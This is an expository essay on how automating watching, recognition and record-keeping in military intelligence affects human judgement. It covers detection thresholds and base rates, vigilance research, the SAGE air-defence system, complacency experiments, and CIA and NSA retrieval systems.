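# The automation of watching, recognising and remembering in military intelligence, and its effect on human judgement

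## What was automated, and how the division between people and machines is described

Military intelligence is the work of finding out what an opponent has, where it is, and what it may do next. Most of this work is watching and filing. People monitor radar screens, go through photographs and video, listen to intercepted messages, and keep records that colleagues can search years later. Since the 1950s, armed forces have handed more and more of this work to computers. The first systems tracked aircraft on radar. Later came searchable stores of intercepts, then software that labels vehicles in drone video, and in the 2020s platforms that combine all of this and propose places to strike. A person usually still makes the formal decision. Since at least 1951, psychologists and engineers have argued about how good that decision can be when a machine has done the watching and remembering that people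 used to do beforehand.

An analyst might search satellite images for mobile missile launchers, the long trucks that carry a missile and raise it to fire. Software cuts each image into small squares, called tiles, and she looks through them. Detection is noticing that something long and straight stands by a treeline. Recognition is telling what class of thing it is, in this case a launcher and not a fuel tanker or a timber lorry. Identification is telling which launcher it is, or whose. All of this is perceptual labour, the work of noticing and recognising things in images, video, sound or radar returns.

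Then she checks the files to see whether anyone has seen a launcher at this farm before, whether a colleague reported a decoy there in the spring, and how old the entry is that lists the barn as a workshop. Mnemonic labour is the work of storing such facts, indexing them, keeping them current, finding them again and connecting them. It overlaps with perceptual labour, since what she notices in a tile depends partly on what she remembers about the place, but the errors differ. If she mistakes a tanker for a launcher, a second look at the same picture may correct the error. But she can read everything correctly and still be wrong if the file calls a building a barracks four years after the army moved out.

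*What to Automate* (2013) uses Raja Parasuraman and Victor Riley's 1997 definition of automation, in which a machine, usually a computer, carries out a function that a person used to carry out. Under this definition, one has to know what people did before a system was introduced to say what it automated.

### Hits, false alarms and base rates

Suppose the analyst uses computer vision, software that finds and labels objects in images or video. The software scores every tile by how much it resembles a launcher, and someone picks a threshold. The analyst receives the tiles that score above it as alerts, and nobody looks at the rest.

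Two numbers measure how well this works. The hit rate is the share of real launchers that the software flags, and the false-alarm rate is the share of launcher-free tiles that it flags. A third number, the base rate, is how common launchers are among all the tiles, and it does not depend on the software.

Say there are 10,000 tiles and 10 of them contain a launcher. The detector has a hit rate of 90% and a false-alarm rate of 1%, which sounds excellent. It flags 9 of the 10 launchers. It also flags 1% of the other 9,990 tiles, which is about 100. The analyst receives roughly 109 alerts, of which 9 are real, or about 8%. In general:

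share of alerts that are real = (base rate × hit rate) ÷ (base rate × hit rate + (1 − base rate) × false-alarm rate)

Before any alert, the odds that a given tile holds a launcher are 1 to 999. An alert multiplies those odds by 90 (the hit rate divided by the false-alarm rate), which raises them to about 1 to 11, so the alert is very informative but still probably wrong.

Accuracy is a poor guide here. This detector is right on about 99% of tiles, but one that never flagged anything would be right on 99.9% and would be useless. The share of alerts that are real also depends on where the software is used. In a launcher depot where 1,000 of the 10,000 tiles hold a launcher, it would produce 900 true alerts and 90 false ones, so about 91% of alerts would be real. An analyst who learned to trust it there would trust it far too much over open farmland.

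Moving the threshold reduces one kind of error but increases the other. The table below is for the same detector and 10 launchers, and is based on the textbook model in which the scores of launcher tiles and empty tiles form two bell curves of equal width. Real detectors follow that model only roughly.

| Threshold | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | True alerts | False alerts | Launchers missed | Share of alerts that are real |
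|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 70% | 0.1% | 7 | about 10 | 3 | about 41% |
| Middle | 90% | 1% | 9 | about 100 | 1 | about 8% |
| Loose | 99% | 10% | about 10 | about 1,000 | almost none | about 1% |

At half a minute per tile, the analyst's review takes under ten minutes at the strict setting, just under an hour at the middle one, and more than eight hours at the loose one. Looking at all 10,000 tiles would take her about 83 hours, which is why she has the software. Whoever picks the threshold, who may well be an engineer she has never met, decides how many missed launchers to accept in order to save her time.

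Her checking can also correct only one kind of error. She can reject false alerts because she sees them, but she never sees a launcher that scored just below the threshold.

### What people and machines each do better

The best-known early attempt to divide such work between people and machines came from civil aviation. Ten psychologists wrote *Human Engineering for an Effective Air-Navigation and Traffic-Control System* (Fitts, Henneman and colleagues, 1951) for the US Air Navigation Development Board. The report made eleven statements about what people did better and what machines did better, which engineers still call the Fitts list.

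| People did better in 1951 | Machines did better in 1951 |
|---|---|
| Detecting faint light or sound | Responding fast, and applying great force smoothly |
| Perceiving patterns of light or sound | Repetitive, routine tasks |
| Improvising and using flexible procedures | Storing information briefly, then erasing all of it |
| Storing a great deal for a long time and recalling the relevant part | Deductive reasoning, including calculation |
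| Inductive reasoning | Doing many different things at once |
| Exercising judgement | |

The launcher analyst's entire job falls in the left-hand column. Fitts and his colleagues had reasons for each entry. The eye can detect the flare of a match 15 miles away on a dark night. People can recognise their own car when it is dusty, in poor light or from odd angles, and engineers had built no instrument that versatile. Machines had memories, but they could not recall the one old case relevant to a new problem.

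Their remarks on judgement matter more for intelligence work than the list. They traced judgement largely to memory, because an experienced controller facing a new kind of emergency draws on similar cases he has seen or heard about. If that is right, an organisation that hands recall to a machine should expect people's judgement to change too.

The psychologists qualified their list by admitting that they could not foresee what engineers would build. By 2011 several entries were out of date. De Winter and Dodou (2011), in *Why the Fitts list has persisted throughout the history of function allocation*, noted that computers already beat people at chess and, under some conditions, at recognising faces. They also reported that in 1962 Fitts himself called the attempt at a list "trivial and somewhat misleading". He had come to think that if psychologists understood how a person performs a function,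 engineers could in principle build something to perform it at least as well. On that view, an entry in the human column marked a function that psychologists had not yet explained, rather than a permanent human advantage.

Sidney Dekker and David Woods, whose work de Winter and Dodou discuss at length, make a different complaint. They reject the idea that a designer can hand a person's task to a computer and leave everything else unchanged. They argue that using a computer's strength creates new human strengths and weaknesses, often ones that nobody expected. De Winter and Dodou reply that this doesn't help an engineer decide whether to automate a particular function, whereas the list provides a rule, which is to automate it if the machine does it better. That seems a fair defence of the list as a prediction of what organisations will automate. The list is much weaker as a description of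 the job that remains afterwards, which is what matters for the analyst with her 109 alerts.

### Licklider's working day

J. C. R. Licklider, an American psychologist, approached the division between people and machines by asking how a thinking person spends time. He kept a record of his own working hours in the spring and summer of 1957. In *Man-Computer Symbiosis*, Licklider (1960) reported that about 85% of what he counted as thinking time went on getting into a position to think. He spent far longer finding information than digesting it. When he wanted to compare six experiments on how well listeners understand speech against background noise, he found that no two experimenters had measured the noise in the same way. He calculated for several hours to make the results comparable, then saw what he needed in a few seconds. He also found, with some embarrassment, that he often chose problems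 by how much clerical work they involved.

He proposed a partnership in which people would set the goals, frame the hypotheses and judge the results, while computers would do the searching, calculating and plotting in between. Computers would also do as much pattern-matching and recognising of relevance as they usefully could, but in a secondary role. People would also handle very improbable situations, which are so varied that together they are too likely to neglect. He distinguished this partnership from the semi-automatic systems of his day, whose designers had aimed at full automation, fallen short, and left the operators with the tasks that could not feasibly be automated.

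One man's diary is weak evidence, as Licklider himself said, but most people who have done research will recognise what he describes, as would an intelligence analyst who spends her morning pulling files. The weak point is his unargued assumption that the preparation can be separated from the thinking. Some of those hours were presumably just clerical, but a person who reconciles six incompatible experiments by hand also learns which of them is sloppy. An analyst who leafs through a file to find one date sees the twenty entries around it. If a machine brings her only the date, she saves time but misses whatever she would have learned from those entries.

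### Stages and levels

Fitts and Licklider mostly wrote as if a job went either to a person or to a machine. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, gave designers a finer description, which engineers and military writers still use. It splits a task into four stages: acquiring information, analysing it, deciding what to do, and acting. Designers can automate each stage to a different degree.

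They described the degree of automation on a ten-level scale. At level 1 the person does everything without help. At level 2 the computer offers a full set of options, and at level 4 it suggests a single one. At level 5 it carries out its suggestion if the person approves. At level 6 the person has a limited time to veto the suggestion before the computer carries it out. At level 10 the computer decides and acts on its own, ignoring the person.

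In the launcher case, scoring the tiles is part of acquiring information. Matching an alert against earlier sightings and estimating how likely it is to be genuine are part of analysis. Ranking the sites and recommending one for attack is the decision stage, and carrying out the strike is the action stage. An army could automate the first two stages almost completely and keep the decision stage at level 4, where the software recommends a site and an officer is free to accept or refuse its recommendation. Engineers call this a decision-support system, in which software gathers the data and makes a recommendation, and a person formally decides.

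The phrase "a human decides" describes only one of the scheme's four stages. The officer at level 4 may have full authority and yet know nothing about the site except what the automated stages passed along. A threshold that drops 9,900 tiles without his knowledge narrows his options before the decision stage begins, and rating that stage alone won't reveal this. Parasuraman and his co-authors recognised this sort of problem. They argued that automation changes what people do as well as replacing some of it, and they wanted designers to judge a system by how it affects the operator's workload, situation awareness, complacency and skill.

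### Bainbridge's ironies

The most influential argument about what happens to the operator is older, and comes from Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London who studied people running industrial plants. In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), she described how designers who think operators are unreliable try to remove them by automating as much as possible. The operators keep the tasks that the designers couldn't work out how to automate, an arbitrary collection that may come with little support. These are mostly checking that the machine works properly and stepping in when it doesn't.

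When very little happens, even a highly motivated person cannot maintain effective visual attention for more than about half an hour. Psychologists call this decline in attention the vigilance decrement. An automatic alarm can take over the watching, but then somebody has to notice when the alarm fails. Making operators keep a written log doesn't solve the problem either, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

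Stepping in is no easier. Skills fade without use, and knowledge is easy to recall only if it is used often, so an expert who has spent a year watching a machine may no longer be an expert. She also knows less about what has been happening than if she had been doing the work herself. Bainbridge pointed out that operators of manual plants would come in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing. When a machine hands over, something unusual has probably gone wrong, so the operator needs more skill than average, but lack of practice has left her with less. Bainbridge also worried that later generations of operators would never get the experience of running a plant by hand, which the first supervisors of automated plants could rely on.

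Managers install a machine because it decides better or faster than a person, and then ask a person to check its decisions, a task Bainbridge called impossible. The operator cannot follow the decisions in real time and can only judge whether they look acceptable. But if the managers bought the machine because human judgement wasn't adequate to the problem, it is unclear what standard the operator should use. The most reliable systems may also need the most spending on training, because their operators get the least practice.

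Little of this was entirely new. De Winter and Dodou point out that the 1951 report had already warned that people "are poor monitors" and that pilots who rely on the autopilot may lose their skill. Fitts and his colleagues also suggested that machines should monitor people. Morris Viteles, who chaired the committee that commissioned the work, cautioned in his foreword that readers might dispute the point about monitoring and that research should settle it. *Supervisory Control Systems* (National Research Council, 1983) described a growing class of jobs that combined very high responsibility with very little to do.

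Bainbridge had chemical plants and cockpits in mind, and her argument applies unevenly to intelligence. The launcher analyst doesn't have to take over the controls within seconds. She can usually call up the image again and take her time, unless her commanders have promised a strike within minutes. But she is worse off for feedback, which Bainbridge held was necessary, along with use, for developing working knowledge. Operators can soon tell when a plant drifts off course, while an analyst may never find out that she missed a launcher.

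### Trusting a machine too much or too little

Later writers named the ways that relying on a machine can go wrong. Automation bias means giving a machine's output more weight than its accuracy warrants. Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita (2024), in *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, describe users who favour a system's suggestion even when other information contradicts it. This bias leads to two kinds of mistake. In an error of omission, a person fails to act because the machine gave no alert. For example, the analyst has a report of a launcher near the farm but doesn't open the tile because it has no flag. In an error of commission, a person acts on wrong advice, as when the analyst reports a flagged fuel tanker to her superiors as a launcher.

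Complacency means checking an automated system less often than its error rate calls for. Many authors treat it as part of automation bias, and the two tend to occur together, but they are separable. Automation bias concerns how much weight the analyst gives the machine's answer, and she may check that answer every time and still persuade herself that it is right.

Algorithm aversion, the opposite of automation bias, means rejecting machine advice that is better than one's own judgement. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, note that it gets less attention than automation bias in military debates, partly because current AI systems tend to fail by producing plausible falsehoods, which people are liable to believe. They argue that aversion can do just as much harm. They also point out that a person who is free of automation bias is not necessarily averse, and may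 be relying on the machine about as much as is warranted.

All of these definitions depend on the machine's actual accuracy, and applying them without knowing it is guesswork. The analyst with 109 alerts ought to reject about 100 of them, but an observer who saw only the rejections might think she was averse to algorithms. If she rejected all 109, she would be right 92% of the time but miss every launcher. Hindsight can mislead an observer in a similar way. Suppose a machine's advice has been right 99 times in 100 under the same conditions, nothing else the analyst knows contradicts it, and she follows it in the one case where it is wrong. She has made an error of commission, but whether she showed automation bias depends on what she could have checked, how long it would have taken, and whether anyone had told her how often the machine was wrong.

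## Radar watchkeeping and the SAGE air-defence computers

During the Second World War, British aircraft used radar to search the Bay of Biscay for German submarines. A U-boat on the surface appeared as a small blip on the operator's screen, and an operator might watch for hours without seeing one. Operators were well trained and had every reason to care, but they missed more blips as a watch went on, according to *Vigilance and Target Detection*, a National Academies review of research on the problem. Radar detected some submarines that still got past the aircraft because nobody noticed the blip.

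In 1943 the Royal Air Force asked the psychologist Norman Mackworth to investigate. He first studied the operators' working conditions and then reproduced the essentials in a laboratory (Hemmerich, Luna and colleagues, 2025, *Understanding vigilance and its decrement*). In his clock test, a pointer about six inches long moved around a plain white surface in small jumps, one every second. Twelve times in each half-hour, at irregular intervals, it jumped twice the usual distance, and the watcher had to report it. About one movement in 150 was therefore a target. Some servicemen watched for one hour, some for two, and others for two half-hours with a half-hour rest between them.

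In the two-hour watch, the men detected about 84% of the double jumps in the first half-hour, 74% in the second, 73% in the third and 72% in the fourth. Most of the decline came between the first and second half-hours, and the half-hour averages probably hide some of the early loss. *Vigilance and Target Detection* cites a later review that found at least half of the final loss occurs within 15 minutes, so Mackworth's 84% may already include some decline.

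*The vigilance decrement* (Klein and Feltmate, 2025) reports that Mackworth could reduce or eliminate the decline with a half-hour break, a telephone call during the watch, or feedback on how the watcher was doing. Urging people to be especially attentive had no effect. The RAF could arrange rest by changing the rota, but feedback was much harder to provide because nobody could tell an operator over the Bay of Biscay that he had just missed a submarine.

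### Why detection falls

One group of theories, known as underload theories, holds that watching is too easy. So little happens that the watcher becomes less alert and starts thinking about something else. *Mapping between cognitive theories and psycho-physiological models of attention system performance* notes that early versions, based on low arousal, could not explain why people find these tasks effortful and stressful, although later versions based on mind-wandering can.

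According to depletion theories, watching is hard and uses up some limited mental resource faster than the watcher can restore it. *Conflict and control in error monitoring during sustained visual discrimination* cites experiments in which accuracy fell further over time when people had to keep spatial information in mind as they watched. But extra work doesn't reliably make the decline worse. When the psychologist Harry Jerison asked people to monitor three displays at once, their performance fell from the first signal, but Jack Adams and his associates found little or no decline when people watched between 6 and 36 sources for several hours, although these observers still missed many signals.

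Mackworth's telephone call is also hard for a depletion theory to explain, because a call gives the watcher far less rest than a half-hour break. The resource may recover quickly, but a theory that doesn't state how quickly can fit almost any result, which may be one reason this dispute has lasted so long.

Alternatively, the watcher may see the signals as well as before but have become less willing to report them. A person has a threshold for reporting, much like the software that scored tiles for missile launchers. Donald Broadbent, a British psychologist, suggested in 1961 that this threshold rises during a watch. If so, hits and false alarms should fall together. If the watcher's sensitivity (her ability to tell targets from non-targets) falls instead, hits should fall without a matching fall in false alarms.

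A rising threshold may even be sensible. New watchers tend to expect more targets than there are, and they report fewer as they learn the true base rate. Klein and Feltmate describe an analysis of 30 published studies that strongly supported this explanation. On this view, watchers miss more targets because they have correctly learned that targets are rare.

Researchers have argued for sixty years about whether people on watch become less sensitive to signals or adopt a stricter threshold for reporting them. In 1963 Broadbent and Margaret Gregory found a stricter threshold and no loss of sensitivity, while Jane Mackworth and a colleague found a real loss of sensitivity on a different clock task. Raja Parasuraman's 1979 experiments seemed to reconcile the two results. In one, people listened to a series of tones and reported any that was slightly louder. Their sensitivity fell at 30 tones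 a minute but not at 15. Sensitivity didn't fall at either speed when people listened for a tone within a burst of noise, which didn't require them to remember how loud earlier sounds had been. But a 1995 review of 42 studies found losses of sensitivity in most of the conditions it examined, including many slow tasks and tasks that didn't require comparison with a remembered signal.

Some of those losses may be artefacts of measurement. Suppose a watcher detects 84% of targets at first and 72% later, and at first gives a false alarm on 1% of non-targets. In the model with two bell curves, a stricter threshold by itself would lower her false-alarm rate to about 0.3%. Over 1,800 non-targets, her false alarms would fall from 18 to about 6, which a researcher can see. In a short test with 200 non-targets, they would fall from 2 to less than 1, which the researcher can hardly distinguish from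 no change, and so the researcher may conclude that the watcher's sensitivity fell.

David Thomson and colleagues tested this by asking people to respond to the names of four-legged animals. They included the names of other animals as lures, to produce more false alarms. The usual calculation, which grouped lures with ordinary objects, showed a loss of sensitivity. When they compared responses to targets and lures only, the loss disappeared but the stricter threshold remained. Klein and Feltmate think this is a good warning about short modern tests but not enough to dismiss every earlier finding.

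Lapses of attention can look like a stricter threshold, because a watcher who is looking out of the window doesn't respond to anything, so hits and false alarms both fall. Hemmerich and colleagues report that one recent study, which tested signals of different strengths, found a stricter threshold, lower sensitivity and more lapses, but that later work with the same method found only the changes in threshold and lapses to be robust. The later result seems the best current reading, although no single explanation fits every task.

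How a commander should respond to missed blips depends on the cause. If he suspects that operators are reporting only the blips they are sure of, he can tell them to report doubtful ones too and accept more wasted searches. This won't help an operator whose attention has lapsed, because he hasn't noticed the blip at all. Changing the display might help in both cases. In 1971 Broadbent concluded from the studies up to then that detection does not decline when a signal stays in view. A radar echo soon fades, but a computer can store it and keep it on the screen.

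### What SAGE took over

At the start of the 1950s, people at American radar stations watched for echoes and read out the positions over the telephone, and others marked them on large plotting boards. The work required perception to notice each echo and memory to connect it with earlier ones from the same aircraft. The process was slow, and a large raid could overwhelm it.

After the Soviet Union tested an atomic bomb in 1949, the US Air Force asked engineers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology to find a way to do this work by computer. The result was SAGE, the Semi-Automatic Ground Environment. Its first direction centre opened in 1958 in a windowless concrete building in New Jersey, which housed a very large IBM computer and its operators. The Air Force ran the system until the early 1980s.

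The first step took place at the radar station. An aircraft reflects several radar pulses in succession as the beam sweeps over it, while random noise rarely produces a run of returns at the same distance. Electronic equipment detected such runs, recorded the range and bearing of each as digits, and sent them to the direction centre by telephone line. This automated the judgement that the operators over the Bay of Biscay had made by eye, and the equipment applied the same threshold at all hours.

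At the direction centre, the computer converted reports from many radars to positions on one map and linked them into tracks. If an aircraft was flying eight miles a minute and the radar antenna turned once every 12 seconds, the next echo should appear about 1.6 miles further along. The program searched a small area around that point. If it found an echo, it added it to the track, revised its estimate of the aircraft's speed and heading, and predicted the next position. If it found nothing, it could continue the track for a while using the old estimate.

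The operators saw the tracks as symbols on a round screen and could choose which kinds of information to show. To select a track, an operator pointed a light gun at its symbol and pulled the trigger. The computer drew the symbols one after another, so when the gun's light sensor registered a flash, the selected symbol was the one just drawn. The operator could then use switches to ask for details or give an instruction.

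People still started tracks where clutter made the program unreliable, and corrected its errors, such as assigning new echoes to the wrong aircraft when two crossed. Operators at the radar stations measured altitude with separate height-finding radars. Officers in the direction centre decided which fighters or missiles to send against each track, and the computer calculated the course to intercept.

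The most important task left to people was identification. Ordinary radar could detect an aircraft and measure its speed from successive echoes, but it could not distinguish a Soviet bomber from an American airliner. A friendly military aircraft could answer a coded radio signal, but one that did not answer might be civilian or have broken equipment. Most of the evidence therefore came from sources other than radar, above all the flight plans that pilots had filed.

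The computer took over much of the remembering here too. It stored the flight plans and compared them with the tracks, and identification officers dealt with the ones that didn't match. A mismatch could mean that an aircraft was late or off course, or that someone had entered its flight plan wrongly. The officers could telephone air traffic control, and if that failed, the Air Force could send a fighter to look. Identification stayed with people because they had to piece together evidence from several organisations, and sometimes from a pilot sent to collect it. The crews of the Aegis and Patriot missile systems later had to identify aircraft in far less time.

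Nobody knows how well the officers would have done in a war, because no Soviet bombers attacked while the system was in service. A controller could become very good at identifying unknown tracks as late airliners without anyone learning whether he would recognise a real attacker. Only exercises, in which American aircraft played the attackers, could give a hit rate, and operators usually expect an attack during an exercise.

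### Watching the machine

In a SAGE direction centre, people no longer had to search for every faint echo, but they had to notice when the program had lost an aircraft. Bainbridge later argued that automation in general leaves people to monitor it. Parasuraman, who had worked on the vigilance decrement, and his colleagues tested how well people do such monitoring.

*Adaptive Automation and Human Performance* (Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues, 1992) describes an experiment with 24 adults who used a simple flight simulator. Each person had to keep a target centred with a joystick, manage fuel by switching pumps on and off, and supervise a computer that monitored four gauges, all at the same time. In each ten-minute block, 16 faults appeared on the gauges. If the computer detected a fault, a red light came on and the computer corrected it. If it missed one, a green "OK" light stayed on and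 the person had ten seconds to notice the fault and press a key.

The experimenters varied how reliable the computer was. For half of the people, it caught the same number of the 16 faults in every block, either 14 or 9. For the other half, it alternated between 14 and 9 from one block to the next. Everyone did twelve blocks, spread over four sessions, and the experimenters switched off the automatic monitoring for the last two. They told everyone to concentrate on steering and fuel, but warned them that the computer was not completely reliable and that they had to catch any faults it missed.

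Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh published what appears to be the same experiment in 1993, and it became the standard reference on complacency. On average, people whose computer varied in reliability noticed about 82% of the faults it missed, compared with about 33% for people whose computer had constant reliability. The difference was not significant in the first ten minutes, but it was in every later block. When the experimenters switched off the computer's monitoring, the constant-reliability group improved but did not catch up.

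At the detection rates above, person and computer together would have caught about 95% of all faults in the variable group and 81% in the constant group. This difference came from the people, because the two versions of the computer missed the same average share of faults, about 28%.

Parasuraman and his colleagues attributed it to people judging the computer early and no longer looking closely if it behaves the same way in every block, but staying open-minded if its reliability keeps changing. Surprisingly, whether the computer missed two faults per block or seven made no significant difference within the constant group. Neglecting to check a gauge monitor that misses 44% of faults is hard to defend as a sensible use of time. But the instructions had told people to concentrate on the other tasks, and the experiment counted the faults they detected rather than how often they looked. It is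 therefore somewhat indirect evidence of complacency, if complacency means checking too seldom.

In another experiment in the 1993 article, people who had only the gauges to supervise detected failures very efficiently, whether the computer's reliability was constant or variable. This limits what one can conclude about watching in general. People evidently could supervise the computer, but they stopped when other tasks competed for their attention, as they usually would in a cockpit or a command post.

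Operators of automated systems sometimes have little to do but watch. In *Boredom and Distraction in Multiple Unmanned Vehicle Supervisory Control*, Mary Cummings and colleagues (2013) had people supervise a simulated team of largely automated unmanned vehicles for four hours. The vehicles needed input only every 10, 20 or 30 minutes, depending on the experimental condition. Participants were distracted for almost half of the session.

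One participant was distracted for almost a third of the time but still had the second-best score, only 1% below the best, because he kept switching his attention back to the vehicles. This seems a reasonable way to do a dull job when requests for input stay on the screen. It would presumably have worked badly over the Bay of Biscay, where a blip could appear and disappear while the operator was looking elsewhere.

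There is fairly good evidence that the vigilance decrement is not limited to laboratory volunteers like these, although critics of such research often object that trained crews defending a convoy or a country would do better. It was discovered among trained crews in wartime, and Mackworth then reproduced it with servicemen. Klein and Feltmate mention that researchers have even found it in rats and jumping spiders, so it is hard to blame on the indifference of students.

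The decline may differ in size on a real watch. A clock test has 24 targets an hour, while a real watch may have none for weeks. Most laboratory watchers also sit alone, whereas SAGE operators had colleagues and supervisors around them. Practice may also reduce the decline. *Vigilance and Target Detection* describes an experiment in which people showed no decline after practising a detection task over several hundred trials, until it became automatic.

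The complacency result is harder to apply to trained crews. Participants in the experiment had ten minutes of practice and used a computer that missed at least one fault in eight, far more than most organisations would accept in an alarm. A professional who has worked with a system for years may know which faults it tends to miss. But she may also have seen it work correctly thousands of times, and steady reliability made the volunteers stop looking. Parasuraman and his colleagues suspected that complacency could still do harm with automation that was right more than 99% of the time. Their experiment could not test this, because at that rate a person supervising 16 faults per block would see only about one failure an hour.

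## Intelligence files and intercepts: from card indexes to machine search and summary

The SAGE computer had to store a flight plan for a few hours, but an intelligence report may be needed for a question that nobody asks until ten years after it arrives. Before computers, finding old reports depended on registries, the offices where clerks numbered each incoming paper, put it in a folder, and wrote index cards for the people, places and subjects in it. To find everything on a factory director, a clerk looked up his card and then went to the cabinets listed on it. Experienced clerks also knew things that weren't on any card, such as which of two men with the same surname had died.

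Analysts also kept their own files. In *On Processing Intelligence Information*, a talk from about 1958, the CIA official Paul Borel said that researchers felt insecure without them. He worried that a researcher with a full cabinet would assume it held every relevant document. One author had recently published a report without checking the agency's Biographic Register, whose staff found about a hundred errors or omissions in the report.

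### Intellofax and Walnut

About 1,500 different documents reached the CIA's Document Division every day, in 15 copies each on average. Its staff had to decide which of some 150 offices and individuals should see each one, and the library had to be able to find them later. The CIA's *The Intellofax System*, a draft internal history, traces the agency's machine index to an instruction of July 1947. The name Intellofax referred to the system's combination of IBM punched cards with facsimile copying.

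A classifier read each report and assigned codes for its subject, area, source, date and level of secrecy. Operators punched these codes into one end of a card, which also had room for up to 200 words of ordinary print, such as the title and perhaps an abstract. The report itself went onto microfilm. When Borel spoke, the collection held two million reports and eight million index cards.

In Borel's example, an analyst asked for everything on the movement of iron ore from Hainan to Japan between 1955 and 1958, classified no higher than Secret and excluding the CIA's own sources. A librarian translated the request into codes, and sorting machines pulled out the matching cards. A scanner then copied the printed part of each card onto a strip of paper, which the analyst received as a bibliography.

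The machines took over the sorting, but people still had to understand the reports, and they now had to do so in advance, guessing what colleagues would want to know years later. The list of subject codes grew from 980 in 1948 to about 15,000 by 1959. When the Korean War began in 1950, analysts asked for everything on Korea, but the staff could not supply it quickly because they had filed the cards by subject. The codes also could not show that one report concerned China, the Soviet Union and North Korea together. The staff redesigned the cards and started a second file arranged by area.

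Persistent customers could also distort the index. The section on plant diseases ended up with 68 codes covering wheat, rye, barley, oats and other crops, which the CIA's historian cites as an example of how not to build a classification. The CIA's *Toward Federal Intelligence Memory* argued that a central reference service should follow intelligence priorities, not just the number of requests.

Borel described a test in which three analysts searched for documents on five subjects typical of their office's reports. Intellofax did well with specific things such as trucks, factories and serial numbers, but less well with broad subjects such as industrial investment in China. The analysts also compared the results with their own files and found that the system had missed some of the documents in them. This was a useful check, and a rare one in that it involved actual intelligence staff, but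 it could reveal a missed document only if an analyst already had a copy.

The analysts' memories were not a reliable standard either. Another draft of the CIA history mentions requesters who were sure which agency had issued a document but turned out to be wrong when the staff repeated the search for all sources. Requesters made the same mistake with dates.

Intellofax needed a large staff. About 30 people worked on coding and another 50 to 60 on the machines, though only 10 to 15% of questions to the library's information section needed an Intellofax search. The CIA ran the system until 1967, according to *The Intellofax System Introduction*.

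Meanwhile the agency had turned to IBM for a more automated system called Walnut. An April 1959 memorandum in the CIA's *WALNUT Proposal* (1959) recommends accepting IBM's offer to build it. The memorandum went to the Deputy Director for Plans, whose staff ran the CIA's secret operations, so Walnut was probably not a simple replacement for the library's system. *The walnut system* (Bradshaw, 1962) describes a prototype that held the index, the abstracts and tiny photographic images of the documents together, so a searcher no longer had to go from a card index to a separate film file. The CIA has blacked out most of the proposal, and it is not publicly known how well Walnut's users found what they needed.

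### Harvest and the choice of keywords

Intellofax relied on somebody reading every report. The National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications and breaks their codes, collected far too many messages for people to read them all. In 1962 it began using Harvest, a machine IBM had built for it by adding special equipment to one of the fastest computers of the time.

Harvest was designed for long streams of text. Its added processor could read two streams of characters from memory, compare or combine them, and output a third. It could also use the characters of a word to calculate where in memory to look for a matching entry, which is much faster than checking the word against each item in a list.

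The tapes came from an automated library called Tractor. Under the control of a program, it could select any of up to 480 cartridges, load it and thread the tape, which clerks did by hand in an ordinary computer centre. The library could hold about 44 billion characters. The NSA museum's *Computer Development* (2021) calls Tractor the first fully automated storage and retrieval system, and dates Harvest's retirement to 1976.

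The best-known figure for Harvest's speed comes from a 1960s efficiency report quoted in a news article that i360Gov republished in 2013. In 3 hours and 50 minutes, the computer scanned more than seven million messages of about 500 characters each for any of 7,000 words or phrases. That is about 500 messages, or 250,000 characters, a second. Tractor's drives could supply over a million characters a second, so the claim is at least physically plausible. A person spending 20 seconds on each message would have needed about 19 working years.

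The published figure doesn't include how many messages matched. If 1% did, the machine would have selected 70,000 messages in under four hours, and reading them at the same pace would have taken one person almost ten weeks. An agency in that position has to hire more readers, leave some matches unread or shorten the list of words.

People therefore read only the messages that match the list. The list works somewhat like the threshold in the launcher detector. A launcher that scores just below the threshold is usually hard to see, perhaps because trees cover half of it, but a message that contains no listed word may be clear to a human reader. "The guests arrive on Thursday, so clear the long barn" would interest an analyst who knew that the barn had once held a missile, but it would not match a list containing "missile" and "launcher".

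Analysts can add search words as they learn them, but they learn many of them from messages that matched earlier ones. If a new unit uses entirely unfamiliar vocabulary, its messages may never reach anyone who could see that the new words are worth adding. Analysts can reduce this risk by reading a random sample of unmatched messages, though that is hard to justify when they already have a backlog of matched ones.

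Around the same time, the US Air Force was testing a similar method for distributing reports. Borel described a machine that stored up to 20,000 words specifying what 160 users wanted to see, compared these with the codes on each new document, and printed a list of recipients. A person still had to code the document, but no longer had to remember who might want it.

More recent collection uses selectors, such as an email address that belongs to a target. *Government's Response to May 9 2011 Briefing Order* (2011) explains that the US National Security Agency (NSA) sometimes acquired a bundle of several internet communications because one of them was to, from or about a selector. The others might be unrelated to the selector. To find out what it had collected in such bundles during the first half of 2011, the NSA had people review a random sample of about 50,000 bundles from some 13 million.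 A sample like this can measure how much irrelevant material the selectors brought in, but not how much relevant material they missed, because the NSA never collected those messages.

### How much searchers think they have found

Blair and Maron (1985), in *An Evaluation of Retrieval Effectiveness for a Full-Text Document-Retrieval System*, measured what searchers had missed. They studied lawyers defending a company in a large lawsuit. The lawyers had nearly 40,000 documents (about 350,000 pages) in STAIRS, an IBM system that could search the full text for any word or combination of words.

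Two lawyers made 51 requests for information, and two paralegals who knew both the case and the software turned them into searches. The lawyers rated the documents retrieved and could ask for as many further searches as they liked. A request was finished only when the lawyer stated in writing that he or she was satisfied. The lawyers had said beforehand that they needed at least 75% of the relevant documents to defend the case.

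Blair and Maron then looked for relevant documents that the searches had missed. They took random samples from parts of the collection that seemed likely to contain some, and gave the samples to the lawyers to rate. The lawyers did not know that these documents came from outside their own search results.

Across the 40 requests that Blair and Maron measured, an average of 79% of the retrieved documents were relevant, but the searches found only about 20% of all relevant documents. Information scientists call the first number precision, which is the share of alerts that are real, and the second recall, which is the hit rate. The true recall was probably even lower, since the experimenters did not sample the whole collection and may have missed relevant documents elsewhere.

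If a search with average results returns 100 documents, 79 of them will be relevant. A lawyer who believes she has found at least 75% of the relevant documents will think that no more than 26 are missing. At a recall of 20%, about 316 are missing.

The main reason was that documents used different words for the same thing. For one request, the paralegals searched for "accident" together with several names. Other documents called the same accident an "event", a "situation" or a "difficulty", often without mentioning the names. People who were criticising others tended to write "accident", while those who might be to blame preferred phrases such as "unfortunate situation". In another case, the experimenters found that a device called "trap correction" was also called the "wire warp", the "shunt correction system", the "Roman circle method" and the "air truck". They stopped searching after a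 full working week because they had run out of time.

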